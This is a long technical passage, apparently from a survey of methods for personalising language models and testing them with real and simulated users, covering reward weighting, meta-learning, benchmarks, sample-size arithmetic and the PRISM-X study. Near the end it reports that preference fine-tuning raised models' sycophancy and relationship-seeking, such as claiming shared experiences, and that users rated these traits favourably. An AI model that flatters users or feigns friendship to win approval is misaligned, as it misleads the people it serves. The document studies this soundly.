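VRF takes 0.6 milliseconds to compute a new user's weights, while LoRe, PReF and PAL take 83 to 114. For a million users, that is about 10 minutes compared with 23 to 32 hours, not counting the time to process the users' choices. The difference matters if a service updates every user's weights after each message, but a tenth of a second per user is fast enough for weekly updates.

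### Learning how to adapt

The weights in the worked example started at zero, which is an arbitrary choice. Meta-learning treats each user as a small learning problem and trains the system to solve such problems quickly. Cai and colleagues apply it to weighted reward functions and call their method Meta Reward Modeling. For each training user, they use a small part of the data to adjust the weights by one step from a shared starting point w₀, then measure the loss on the rest of that user's choices. They change w₀ and the shared functions to reduce this loss, aiming for a starting point from which one step greatly improves the fit for any user.

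Suppose training had set the starting point at (0.2, 0.6) because most people in the data like depth. Before the user made any choices, the model would give the longer, deeper answer a 60% chance of being chosen. After the same two choices, it would give that answer a 24% chance, close to the 21% from a start at zero. The learned start therefore gives a new user a sensible default and hardly slows the model's adjustment to that user's choices.

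On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling correctly predicted 64.9% of choices, against 64.4% for a pooled model that used the same representation of the text. Fitting each user's weights from scratch, rather than from a learned starting point, lowered accuracy to 63.1%, which is worse than not personalising at all. Using more than two shared functions made little difference.

Cai and colleagues also give more weight in training to users whom the model predicts badly. They multiply each user's loss by σ((loss − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss in the batch and γ is 0.5. If τ is 0.7, a user with a loss of 1.2 gets a weight of 0.73 and one with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.27. This raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of known users from 37.5% to 37.9%.

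Both figures are below a coin toss, but chance alone could produce them even if these users are no harder to learn than others. In Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, each user has about nine test pairs. If a model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would still average about 37%. A high loss can also mean that a user chooses inconsistently, in which case concentrating training on that user would fit the model to noise.

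### FSPO

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies meta-learning to the language model itself, so the system stores no numbers for each user. The prompt contains up to eight of the user's earlier choices, each with the question and both answers, followed by a new question. In training, the researchers pick a user, put some of that user's choices in the prompt, and compute the loss on another choice they held back. Over many users, the model learns to infer from the examples which answer a user would choose.

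They got the best results with IPO, a close relative of DPO:

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

Here h is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. Increasing h always lowers the DPO loss, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed value of h.

In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user from the eight choices, then answers using both the choices and the description. Singh and colleagues trained the description step by rewarding descriptions that came closer to the user's true profile. This method requires a true profile, which their data included because a language model had generated the users.

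#### Building the synthetic users

The main dataset has 1,500 invented people, based on combinations of age, gender and region. Singh and colleagues wanted it to be varied and consistent. When they asked a model for several answers to one question, the answers were almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.94 out of 1. So they had the model list different viewpoints first and write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints included watching videos, following a recipe book and taking a class. With several models writing the answers, similarity fell to 0.71.

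Consistency was harder, because a short profile leaves most questions open. A synthetic user whose profile doesn't mention diet might choose vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When a profile didn't determine a choice, a language model picked an answer at random and added a line to the profile to explain it. Before this step, the synthetic users were about as predictable as people who pick the option they prefer 66% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was about 97%.

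That makes the pattern easy to learn, but real people are much less consistent, as the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. A model that has learned to treat every example as reliable may give too much weight to a real person's mistake.

#### Results with synthetic and real users

A language model that knew the invented profiles compared answers from each method with those of the base model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had general alignment training but none on these users' choices. These are the results on new users and new questions:

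| Method | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|
| Eight choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO on pooled choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Base model with the true profile | 90.9% |

The description gave almost all the benefit of the true profile. FSPO won 65.7% of comparisons with one example from a user, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, and it needed more than four to beat pooled training.

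Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people online, balanced by gender and continent. Each person first chose between pairs of answers, then compared FSPO's answers with another model's on new questions, without knowing which was which. The 11 questions covered harmless topics where people might want recommendations. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on the varied answers.

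This shows that training on synthetic users can produce answers that real people like, but not that the answers suited each person individually. Singh and colleagues trained neither of the models they compared against on the synthetic users' choices. Among the synthetic users, pooled preference training alone beat the base model 72.4% of the time, so generally better answers could account for the whole 68.2%. Singh and colleagues could have tested this by showing some participants answers based on another participant's choices.

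### Scaling up to a million users

A language model generated FSPO's synthetic users. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, looked for more natural variety in online forums and built AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million preference examples, more than 90% of them from Reddit. AlignX contains no people whose preferences the researchers recorded, although the paper's title suggests a million of them.

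To make a training example for AlignX, Li and colleagues had a language model rate the replies to a Reddit post on 90 dimensions, from personality traits and psychological needs to topics of interest. They took two replies with contrasting ratings and labelled one as preferred. The model being trained learns to predict this label, although no person chose between the two replies. For the user's history, the researchers searched other threads for 16 replies with ratings similar to the preferred one. These could come from 16 different people, so an AlignX user is a composite with consistent tastes.

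They used DPO to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these examples. One reads the user's history in its prompt and has to infer the user's preferences from it. The other first converts the history into a positive, negative or neutral preference on each dimension, then reads a short text listing the preferences that aren't neutral.

| What the model knows about the user | History in the prompt | History converted to preferences |
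|---|---|---|
| 16 earlier replies | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| 16 earlier choices | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Written description | 91.4% | 88.5% |

The figures show how often training moved the model towards the preferred reply on new examples, where chance is 50%. A language model wrote each profile after seeing the two replies and which one the user was supposed to prefer, so the profile contains much of the answer. The jump to 91% is therefore weaker evidence for written profiles than it appears. The results from histories, just below 60%, are a better guide to what the model can infer.

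The experiment does show that the model uses the preferences it is given. When Li and colleagues reversed all of a user's preferences, the version with converted preferences reversed its ranking 51% of the time, compared with 3% to 8% for ordinary models. This version also performed better on unfamiliar data. Training on all the examples instead of 7% of them raised its accuracy on P-SOUPS from 76.6% to 81.7%, but lowered the accuracy of the version with the history in its prompt from 76.5% to 63.3%. More data of one kind can evidently teach a model patterns specific to a dataset instead of how to infer a user's preferences.

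Li and colleagues acknowledge that AlignX contains little real interaction between users and language models, and present it mainly as a testbed. Its size makes the training examples more varied, but doesn't show how well the method would serve a million actual users.

### When the loss falls and the answers get worse

A falling training loss doesn't guarantee better answers. DPO's loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen answer changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the answer the user chose. Suppose training makes the chosen answer half as likely as before and the rejected one a hundredth as likely. With β at 1, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.02, while the probability that both answers lost goes to other answers that nobody has judged.

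Jin and colleagues study another way this can happen, in which the wrong answer in a pair is labelled as chosen. Most users never compare answers, so developers often generate several drafts and build pairs from them automatically. A common rule labels the draft that the model's training has made relatively more likely as chosen, and the one it has made relatively less likely as rejected. If the model's habits don't suit Anna, training on these pairs with DPO reinforces them.

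They analyse what one small training step does to the expected usefulness q of the model's answers to a user. If the two drafts pull the model's parameters in unrelated directions with about equal force, and both come from a model close to the current one, the change is roughly proportional to

σ(−z) · (q(chosen) − q(rejected))

Here z is how strongly the model already favours the chosen draft. The step helps only if the chosen draft really is more useful to the user, and it helps most if the model currently ranks the two drafts in the wrong order. Jin and colleagues therefore compute this quantity for every pair of drafts and train on the pair with the highest value.

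In an invented example, Anna would rate draft A at 0.2 and draft B at 0.6, but the model favours A by 1. The common rule trains the model to prefer A to B, although A is 0.4 less useful to her, so the loss falls as the answers get worse. The new rule scores the pair with B preferred at 0.73 × 0.4, or 0.29, and trains on that pair.

In the tests with 50 users, plain DPO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four tasks. On abstracts, ROUGE-1 was 0.249 after plain DPO, 0.367 after fine-tuning alone, and 0.448 with the new selection rule.

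However, the theory doesn't fully explain why plain DPO failed. The chosen answer in that test was always the user's real text, which is the best possible answer by this measure, so the pairs did rank the better answer first. A likelier cause is that the rejected answers, which came from the base model, were too easy to tell apart from human writing, so the model could lower its loss without learning anything about style. Plain DPO did better on book reviews when the rejected answers were other people's real reviews (0.360 against 0.332), which fits this explanation.

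Jin and colleagues also gave the new rule an advantage by using ROUGE both to measure usefulness when selecting pairs and to score the results. No users judged the answers. Whatever the cause, developers should still score sample answers during training rather than rely on the loss.

### Ranking drafts without labelled pairs

Jin and colleagues treat a user's own writing as the standard for a good answer. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the same idea to train a reward model without asking users to compare answers. For each training question, the language model writes 64 drafts with the user's profile in its prompt. Each draft's score is its word overlap with what the user wrote. A small network, the ranker, learns to predict these scores. At test time, it picks the draft with the highest predicted score for a question whose real answer it hasn't seen.

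The method is called factorised ranking because it separates processing the text from scoring it. An ordinary reward model processes the question, profile and draft from scratch. The ranker reuses the numerical representations of these texts that the language model has already computed, so it needs only 2.8 million parameters, whereas the general reward models in the comparison have about 8 billion. One ranker serves every user, and the system stores only a history for each person.

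The ranker picked better drafts than four general reward models on all nine datasets. On explanations of Amazon recommendations, it raised the overlap score from about 0.19 for a single draft to 0.26. It also roughly matched VPL, which had access to labelled pairs from each user.

But the ranker seems to have learned very little about individuals. When Ma and colleagues replaced each user's data with another user's, the overlap score changed by at most 0.0008, about a hundredth of the gain on Amazon. The same was true of VPL and the other trained methods in that comparison. They explain that the drafts were already personalised, because the language model had the user's profile when it wrote them. The ranker only had to recognise which draft most resembled the kind of text people write for that task, and a pooled ranker can do that. The method also needs examples of the user's writing, so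 it suits a tool that drafts emails in Ben's voice better than one that gives him advice.

### Choosing a design

The amounts of data in this table are rough judgements from the studies above, since nobody has tested exact thresholds.

| Design | What the system keeps for each user | Data needed from each user | What happens with a newcomer | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model or adapter | Millions of parameters | Hundreds of choices or a long writing history | Needs a training run | A few heavy users with unusual needs |
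| User embedding (P-DPO) | Ten to tens of thousands of numbers | Dozens of choices, fewer with a shared bank | Gets the generic model until the next training run | A stable group of known users |
| Latent variable (VPL) | A short list of numbers | A few choices | One quick pass through the encoder | Many newcomers, with a large and varied set of training users |
| Weighted reward functions (PReF, LoRe, PAL, VRF) | About 2 to 16 weights | Roughly 5 to 50 choices | A quick fit, or one pass with VRF | Large services where tastes vary along a few lines |
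| Learned starting weights (Meta Reward Modeling) | 2 weights | A few choices | One adjustment from a sensible default | Large services with little data per user |
| Choices in the prompt (FSPO) | The text of about eight choices | About eight choices | Works at once, but makes every prompt longer | Services that can train their own language model |
| Factorised ranking | The user's history | Some of their writing, but no comparisons | Works at once | Writing in a user's style |

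For most services with many users, the safest choice is a weighted combination of shared reward functions, starting each user's weights from learned values. This method stores little for each user, adapts quickly and stays close to the pooled model when there is little evidence about the user. It also works with a language model whose parameters the developer can't change, because the reward model only has to choose between the language model's drafts. However, it can only combine the shared functions, so it will fail a user who cares about something that few others do.

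A service can give newcomers the pooled model, start adjusting each user's weights after about five choices, and train a separate adapter only for people who have provided a lot of data and whose choices the weights still predict badly. Before training an adapter, the developer should retest those people to check whether their choices are consistent.

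## Testing on users and tasks the model has not seen

A personalised model can do well in a test because it has memorised the users in its training data, or because the test questions resemble its training questions. Neither helps a new user, or an existing user who asks for something new. A developer therefore has to keep some users and some kinds of task entirely out of the training data for testing, as well as some individual prompts.

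### Dividing the data

Splitting by user and by task gives four cells. Suppose Anna's choices between draft emails were in the training data, and Ben joined afterwards.

| | Familiar task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen user** | Anna asks for another email | Anna asks for advice on a mortgage |
| **Unseen user** | Ben asks for an email, after a few choices between emails | Ben asks for advice on a mortgage, after a few choices between emails |

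Good results on Anna's emails may come mostly from memorisation. Her mortgage question tests whether the model has learned anything about her that applies beyond emails. Ben's email tests cross-user generalisation, which is how well a method fitted on some users adapts to others from a little data. His mortgage question is the hardest case, and a general-purpose assistant will often face cases like it.

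To fill all four cells, the developer sets aside some users and at least one kind of task before training. The developer then splits each unseen user's choices into two groups, one for the model to learn from and one for the test. For TL;DR, Cai and colleagues used 40 annotators, half of them seen and half unseen. Their models could learn from 100 or 150 pairs per seen user but only 50 per unseen user. TL;DR has only one kind of task, so it can't fill the cells for new tasks.

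The developer should also fix the number of choices per new user in advance, because the number can change which method scores higher. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that reads a few of a person's past choices, describes what the person seems to want, and scores new answers against that description. On real choices from Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A pooled model reached 67.2%, so the personalised model was more accurate only when it had three or four choices.

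### Comparing with a stranger's profile

An accuracy figure needs a baseline. A pooled model shows what the developer could achieve without personalisation. For written answers, the equivalent is an answer from the same language model with no information about the user. The most informative comparison is the swapped-profile control, in which the developer gives the personalised model another user's profile and scores it against the original user's choices.

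Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts 70% of new users' choices when given their own profiles and 67% when given a stranger's, while a pooled model predicts 66%. Of the personalised model's 4-point lead, 3 points depend on whose profile it has. The remaining point persists with a stranger's profile, so it may come from extra training or from seeing examples of how people choose.

The swap should come after training. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), a study of recommender systems, points out that a model trained on swapped data can learn which stranger's data goes with which user. The study freezes the trained model, swaps users only with others who are about equally active, and averages the results of five random swaps.

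Even then, a stranger differs from the user in more than taste. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the user's history. The model was tested on 1,605 articles from 323 users.

| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A patchwork of other users' articles, matched by category and content | 78.4% |
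| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, with the model trained on histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The model scored 10.1 points higher with the user's own history than with a random one, but only 2.3 points higher than a model trained without histories. Swapping in a random history overstates the benefit, because a model that has learned to rely on histories does badly when given a misleading one. Much of the 10.1-point difference also came from subject matter. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the six category labels, without any text, it still scored 8.7 points higher with the user's own history than with a random one.

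Matching the stranger to the user reduces this problem, but a close match can hide a real benefit because similar people tend to have similar tastes. A comparison with random strangers will usually overstate the personal part of the benefit, and one with similar strangers may understate it, so a developer should report both.

In a separate experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained on half the users and tested on all of them. Using the user's own history instead of a similar user's improved results by 3.2 points for seen users but by only 0.65 for unseen ones (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Some of the advantage for seen users may come from the model having memorised them in training. In a small test of film tagging with unseen users, accuracy was 45.1% without a history and about 50% with one, whether the history came from the user, a similar user or a random user. The histories seem to have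 helped by giving the model examples of the task.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a model predicted each evaluator's judgements of answers from examples by either the same person or other people. A single example by the same person gave almost no advantage, but the advantage grew with more examples. It appeared for 20 of 21 evaluators on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness.

Developers can also swap one record at a time. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a record in a user's history with another user's record of similar subject, length and relevance. If the replacement helps just as much, the original was a useful example but gave the model no information specific to that user. The paper uses this comparison to train a system that chooses which records to put in the prompt, but it would work equally well as a test.

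### How many people the test needs

In the worked example, the developer has to establish that the 3-point difference between own and swapped profiles isn't due to chance. The two versions of the model should predict the same choices, because on most of them both will be right or both wrong. Suppose that only the version with the user's own profile is right on 9% of choices, and only the version with the stranger's profile is right on 6%. The variance of the difference on one choice is then

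0.09 + 0.06 − 0.03² ≈ 0.149

This gives a standard deviation of 0.386, and a standard error of 0.386/√n for n independent choices. With 640 choices, the 95% margin of error is 3 points, so a measured difference of 3 points would only just count as significant. If the true difference is 3 points, chance will push the measured one below that about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer needs

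n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.149 / 0.03² ≈ 1,300 choices

Testing the two versions on separate choices would take nearly 3,800 for each version.

Choices by the same person aren't independent, because a profile that helps with one often helps with others. This multiplies the number of choices required by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of test choices per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If ρ is 0.05 and each person makes 10 choices, the test needs about 1,900 choices from 190 people. With 100 choices each, it needs about 7,700 choices from 77 people. Even with unlimited choices from each person, the test would need about 65 people, so five annotators are too few for a question like this.

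These figures are in line with real data. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, the 3.2-point advantage for seen users had a 95% interval from 0.9 to 5.7. The one-point difference between the stranger's profile and the pooled model would be much harder to confirm. Confirming it would take roughly 12,000 choices even if they were independent, and the two models are trained separately. When Romanova and colleagues trained one of their models twice with the same settings, its accuracy changed by one point, so the developer would have to train each model several times and compare the averages.

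The developer should also look at each user's result, but a handful of test choices gives little information about one person. Romanova and colleagues had about five per user. The tenth of users with the largest changes accounted for about half of the total change between own and random histories, but the changes were almost as concentrated when the researchers simulated users who all responded alike. The concentration is therefore weak evidence that personalisation matters greatly to a few people. Under the assumptions in the worked example, even 100 choices from one person leave a margin of error of nearly 8 points. A sensible approach is to publish the spread across users, then collect more choices from those who seem to do worse with personalisation than with the pooled model.

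### Leaks that inflate scores

A leak is any way the model can get information about the test without learning about the user. The simplest leak is a prompt that appears in both training and the test. Even if Ben is a new user, hundreds of training users may have already judged the two emails in his test. The model can then predict the popular choice, or find a training user who agreed with Ben's first few choices and copy that person's other answers. Each prompt and any close rewordings of it should therefore appear only in training or only in the test.

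Near-duplicate users cause a similar problem, mostly in simulated data. PersonalLLM can create new users by mixing the scores of existing reward models in different proportions. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 users from eight reward models, and each mixture gives nearly all the weight to one model. Each reward model then has about 125 near-copies, so almost every "unseen" user closely matches someone in the training data. Lee and colleagues vary how much the simulated users differ, which helps to show how far a result depends on those differences. A developer can also test a simple rule that copies the choices of the most similar training user. If the rule does as well as the personalised model, the test isn't measuring adaptation to new people.

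Simulated users are still common in tests of new methods. *Using Context Is Not Enough*, a September 2026 paper on personalised reward models, uses three datasets, all with constructed users.

The third leak occurs when the same language model writes a user's profile and judges the answers. If the model associates retired teachers with a taste for long explanations, it may write that preference into the profile and then score long answers higher. A tested model with the same stereotype can then score well without reading the profile. The written profiles in AlignX leaked more directly, because they contained much of the answer. Using unrelated models to write the profiles, produce the answers and judge them reduces the risk, but those models may still share stereotypes, so real people should check a sample.

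### The 2025 comparison of methods

Dong and colleagues provided the baseline for later work by testing eight methods on P-SOUPS, TL;DR and PersonalLLM. The methods differed by up to 36% where users disagreed strongly. A shared reward model with an embedding for each user did best overall, beating the second-best method, a separate reward model for each user, by up to 6%. On TL;DR, where users mostly agree, the methods did about equally well, except for one that retrieved a user's three most relevant past choices and added them to the prompt. That method was close to guessing on all three datasets, perhaps because the 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to learn from examples.

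Those results are for seen users on familiar tasks. For unseen users, Dong and colleagues gave each method 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs per user. The best method was group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a small network across many users to predict choices from a few examples. It performed almost as well as separate models trained on about 100,000 pairs. Using the reward model of the most similar known user was only slightly better than using the pooled model. This part of the study used only PersonalLLM, so all the new users were simulated.

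Dong and colleagues also measured the personalisation tax, the loss in general ability or safety that comes with adapting to a user. They took a reward model with good safety and reasoning scores and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. Training on P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM lowered its safety and reasoning accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by up to 20%, but training on TL;DR hardly changed it.

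A reward model with this fault could steer a language model towards unsafe answers, but the experiment did not test any answers. Fine-tuning on narrow data can also damage a model even when the data come from many people. To measure how much of the damage comes from personalisation, a developer would need to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same number of choices, pooled from different users, and compare the losses.

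Results with real people have since changed the ranking of methods. Zhang and colleagues compared several on choices from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |

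GPO, which adapted well to simulated users, did worse than no personalisation, possibly because it trains only a small network on top of a fixed language model, while the pooled reward model could adjust more of its parameters. Real people's inconsistency probably hurts it too.

P-GenRM's advantage seems to come at least partly from personalisation. It can score an answer several times and average the results. With eight scores based on the user's own choices, its accuracy was 73.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM. With eight scores based on similar users' choices, it fell to 66.9% and 57.7%. On PRISM, this 8-point drop is much larger than P-GenRM's 2-point lead over the pooled model, so using someone else's preferences can be worse than using none. Romanova and colleagues found the same pattern.

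### What newer benchmarks test

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on LaMP-QA, a collection of questions that people posted on Stack Exchange forums. Each person had explained what they needed, and LaMP-QA turns that explanation into a checklist. For 2,830 questions, each from a different person, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to follow the checklist and another to avoid it. Reward models then had to pick the answer that followed the checklist. None did so more than 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas, though the newest models tested date from early 2026.

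The models got these scores without any information about the user. The 76% therefore measures how well a general judge can guess a person's needs from the question alone, and doesn't belong in any of the four cells. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99% when given the checklist. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preference, but some of it may be impossible to learn in advance, because a person's past questions may not reveal what they want from this one.

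The paired answers also differ in more than personal fit. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.9 to 5.0. A simple classifier given only stylistic features told chosen answers from rejected ones up to 65% of the time. Rewording every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about 2 points, so wording is unlikely to explain most of their success. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first in all three areas, but it had also written the answers, which may have helped.

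In a separate test of user profiles, Ma and colleagues found that adding a person's past questions to the prompt made existing reward models less accurate. Having another model first convert those questions into a predicted checklist worked better. They also trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena choices and tested them on the new benchmark, where both the users and the tasks were new to the models. Profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

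Zhang and colleagues also used LaMP-QA to test P-GenRM on unseen users and a new task. They trained it on chatbot choices, then gave it three past interactions from each new user. Six language models answered the questions, and three judge models scored the answers against the checklists. P-GenRM's ranking of the six models had an average correlation of 0.64 with the judges' ranking, compared with 0.62 for the far larger Qwen3-235B.

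That is weak evidence of transfer, even though the people were real. With six models to rank, the correlation can only change in steps of about 0.06. P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3-235B in two subject areas and one step behind in the third. A judge could also rank the six models well by their general quality, without using any information about the users. Two of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, had also generated some of the answers.

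In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to recognise a person's writing style from a single example. They used different writers for training and testing, and kept blogs, interview transcripts and chat logs out of the training data. On these new genres, the model chose the text closer to the writer's style 92.3% of the time, up from 72.4% before training. Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times larger and had no special training, scored 93.7%.

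This test also covers unseen users on new tasks, this time with real writers. But all 439 pairs come from three authors, one of whom was also in the validation set, the data used to check a model during training. Many of the wrong answers in the training pairs were machine-written. If that is also true of the test pairs, a model could score well by telling human writing from machine writing. Swapping in another author's example would reveal this, because accuracy would hardly fall.

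*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,000 test cases from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. The users are real, but each profile consists of seven broad categories, such as age band, region and device price range. The benchmark therefore tests adaptation to a type of user more than to an individual, and doesn't fit the four cells.

RealPref, which Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tests whether a model can find and apply preferences in a long chat history. GPT-4.1 created its 100 users and their conversations. The models are not trained on any of these users, so all of them are unseen. Of the 1,300 preferences, 1,000 appear in the history and test familiar subjects. The other 300 test new subjects. For example, someone who has said they buy cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics might ask about cleaning products.

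Scores fell as the history grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and when users hinted at a preference instead of stating it. They fell further when unrelated conversations came between the preference and the question. Models also did worse on new subjects than on familiar ones. At 142,000 tokens, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences helped GPT-5 about as much as searching the history, but at 247,000 tokens searching worked better. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored highest, so current models may cope better with long histories.

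Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers on whether they showed awareness of the preference. This favours answers that mention it, unlike the human ratings in the WildChat study. A language model also decided which new preferences follow from the old ones, but a real person who buys cruelty-free cosmetics might still want the strongest bleach, and the developer could only find out by asking them.

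## Testing with the people the model was adapted to

Most personalisation research does not test its methods with the people they are meant for. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, surveyed 31 personalisation papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. All 31 tested their methods offline, many with synthetic users or language models as judges, and only two also ran a study with real end users. In PRISM-X, the largest such study among the works discussed here, Kirk and colleagues asked people whose preferences they had already collected to try models adapted to those preferences.

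### How PRISM-X worked

The original PRISM data date from late 2023. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then talked to a selection of 21 language models. After each opening prompt, they rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a participant's profile.

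In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences.
- The per-user model was the same model after P-DPO, with an embedding for each participant.
- The prompted model was an untuned Llama with information about the participant in its prompt. Participants got a version with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, at random. The prompt gave either demographic facts alone or those facts plus the person's own statement of preferences and a summary of their past choices.

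Each participant completed four rounds, one each on a free topic, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had not covered emotional wellbeing, so that round tested a new task on seen users. In each round, the participant wrote one prompt, read the four models' answers and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

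### What participants preferred

The first column below gives the favourites after one answer. The others show differences from the generic model after the full conversations.

| Model | First choice | Rating | How personalised it seemed | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user | 31.8% | +5.8 | +7.0 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +5.5 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −3.9 | −$0.22 |

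Training on human preferences clearly helped, about as much on emotional wellbeing as on the familiar topics. Personalising that training added very little. After the full conversations, participants ranked the per-user model above the pooled one in only 51% of comparisons. The difference in ratings was 1.46 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.8.

Even the 1.46-point gap between the two models may be an overestimate. Technical failures affected about 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model failed most often. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for these failures statistically in their main result, but they also repeated the analysis without the affected data. The gap fell to 0.9 points when they excluded the failed conversations, 0.7 when they excluded every round that contained a failure, and 0.4 when they excluded every participant who experienced one. None of these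 gaps is large enough to rule out chance.

The PRISM-X experiment also cannot show that the gap between the per-user and pooled models comes from adapting to individuals. The per-user model had a different training objective and ten extra vectors in front of every prompt, and either could have slightly improved its answers for everybody. Ruling this out would require a swapped-profile control, in which users judge answers generated with someone else's profile, and PRISM-X did not include one.

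Personalisation may also have had little chance to work. Most participants had supplied only a few conversations, two years earlier, and embeddings built from a shared bank can miss unusual tastes. The result is therefore evidence against a large gain from P-DPO with data like these, but weaker evidence about what a method could do with hundreds of recent choices from each person.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that putting user information in the prompt made the answers match people's preferences less well, but this result also needs careful interpretation. Participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version of the prompted model 6 points lower than the 8-billion one. About half the participants used each version, so the average of −3.6 implies roughly −0.6 for the small version and −6.6 for the large one. The small model therefore did about as well with a profile as without, and most of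 the deficit comes from the larger model, which nobody tested without a profile.

The column on how personalised each model seemed suggests that a questionnaire can't rely on this question to measure personalisation. Participants rated the pooled model as more personalised than the generic model, although it had no information about them, and the prompted model as less personalised, although it had their details in its prompt. When they rated the opening answers, the one they liked best was also the one they called most personalised in 79% of rounds. People seem to call an answer personalised largely because they like it.

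### Length, flattery and warmth

The two fine-tuned models wrote longer opening answers, averaging 355 characters each, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose an answer. On that basis, the pooled model's 49 extra characters would raise its odds by about 25%, most of its 31% advantage over the generic model.

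The next table compares each model with the generic one, before and after controlling statistically for length. In the first two columns, a value of 2 means that participants put the model first twice as often as the generic one. An asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance.

| Model | First choice after one answer | Top rank after conversation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.8 → +3.3 |
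| Pooled | 1.31 → 1.02* | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.3 → +2.5 |
| Prompted | 0.80 → 0.98* | 0.80 → 1.00* | −3.6 → −2.0 |

The per-user model's advantage is smaller but remains on all three measures, though only barely on first choice. The pooled model keeps its advantage in the rankings and ratings but loses it on first choice. The prompted model's disadvantage remains only in the ratings.

Kirk and colleagues take the per-user model's results as a sign that adapting to individuals has benefits beyond longer text. That claim depends on how the per-user model compares with the pooled model, but the table compares each model with the generic one. With length controlled, the per-user and pooled models are tied in the rankings and differ by 0.7 points in the ratings. Controlling for length may also remove some real benefits, since an answer can be longer because it contains a useful detail.

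Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 grade the models' side of every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences) by 0.63, and specificity to the user's situation by 0.46. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even when length was held constant.

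Multiplying the change in each trait by its link with ratings gives a rough idea of how much it contributed.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

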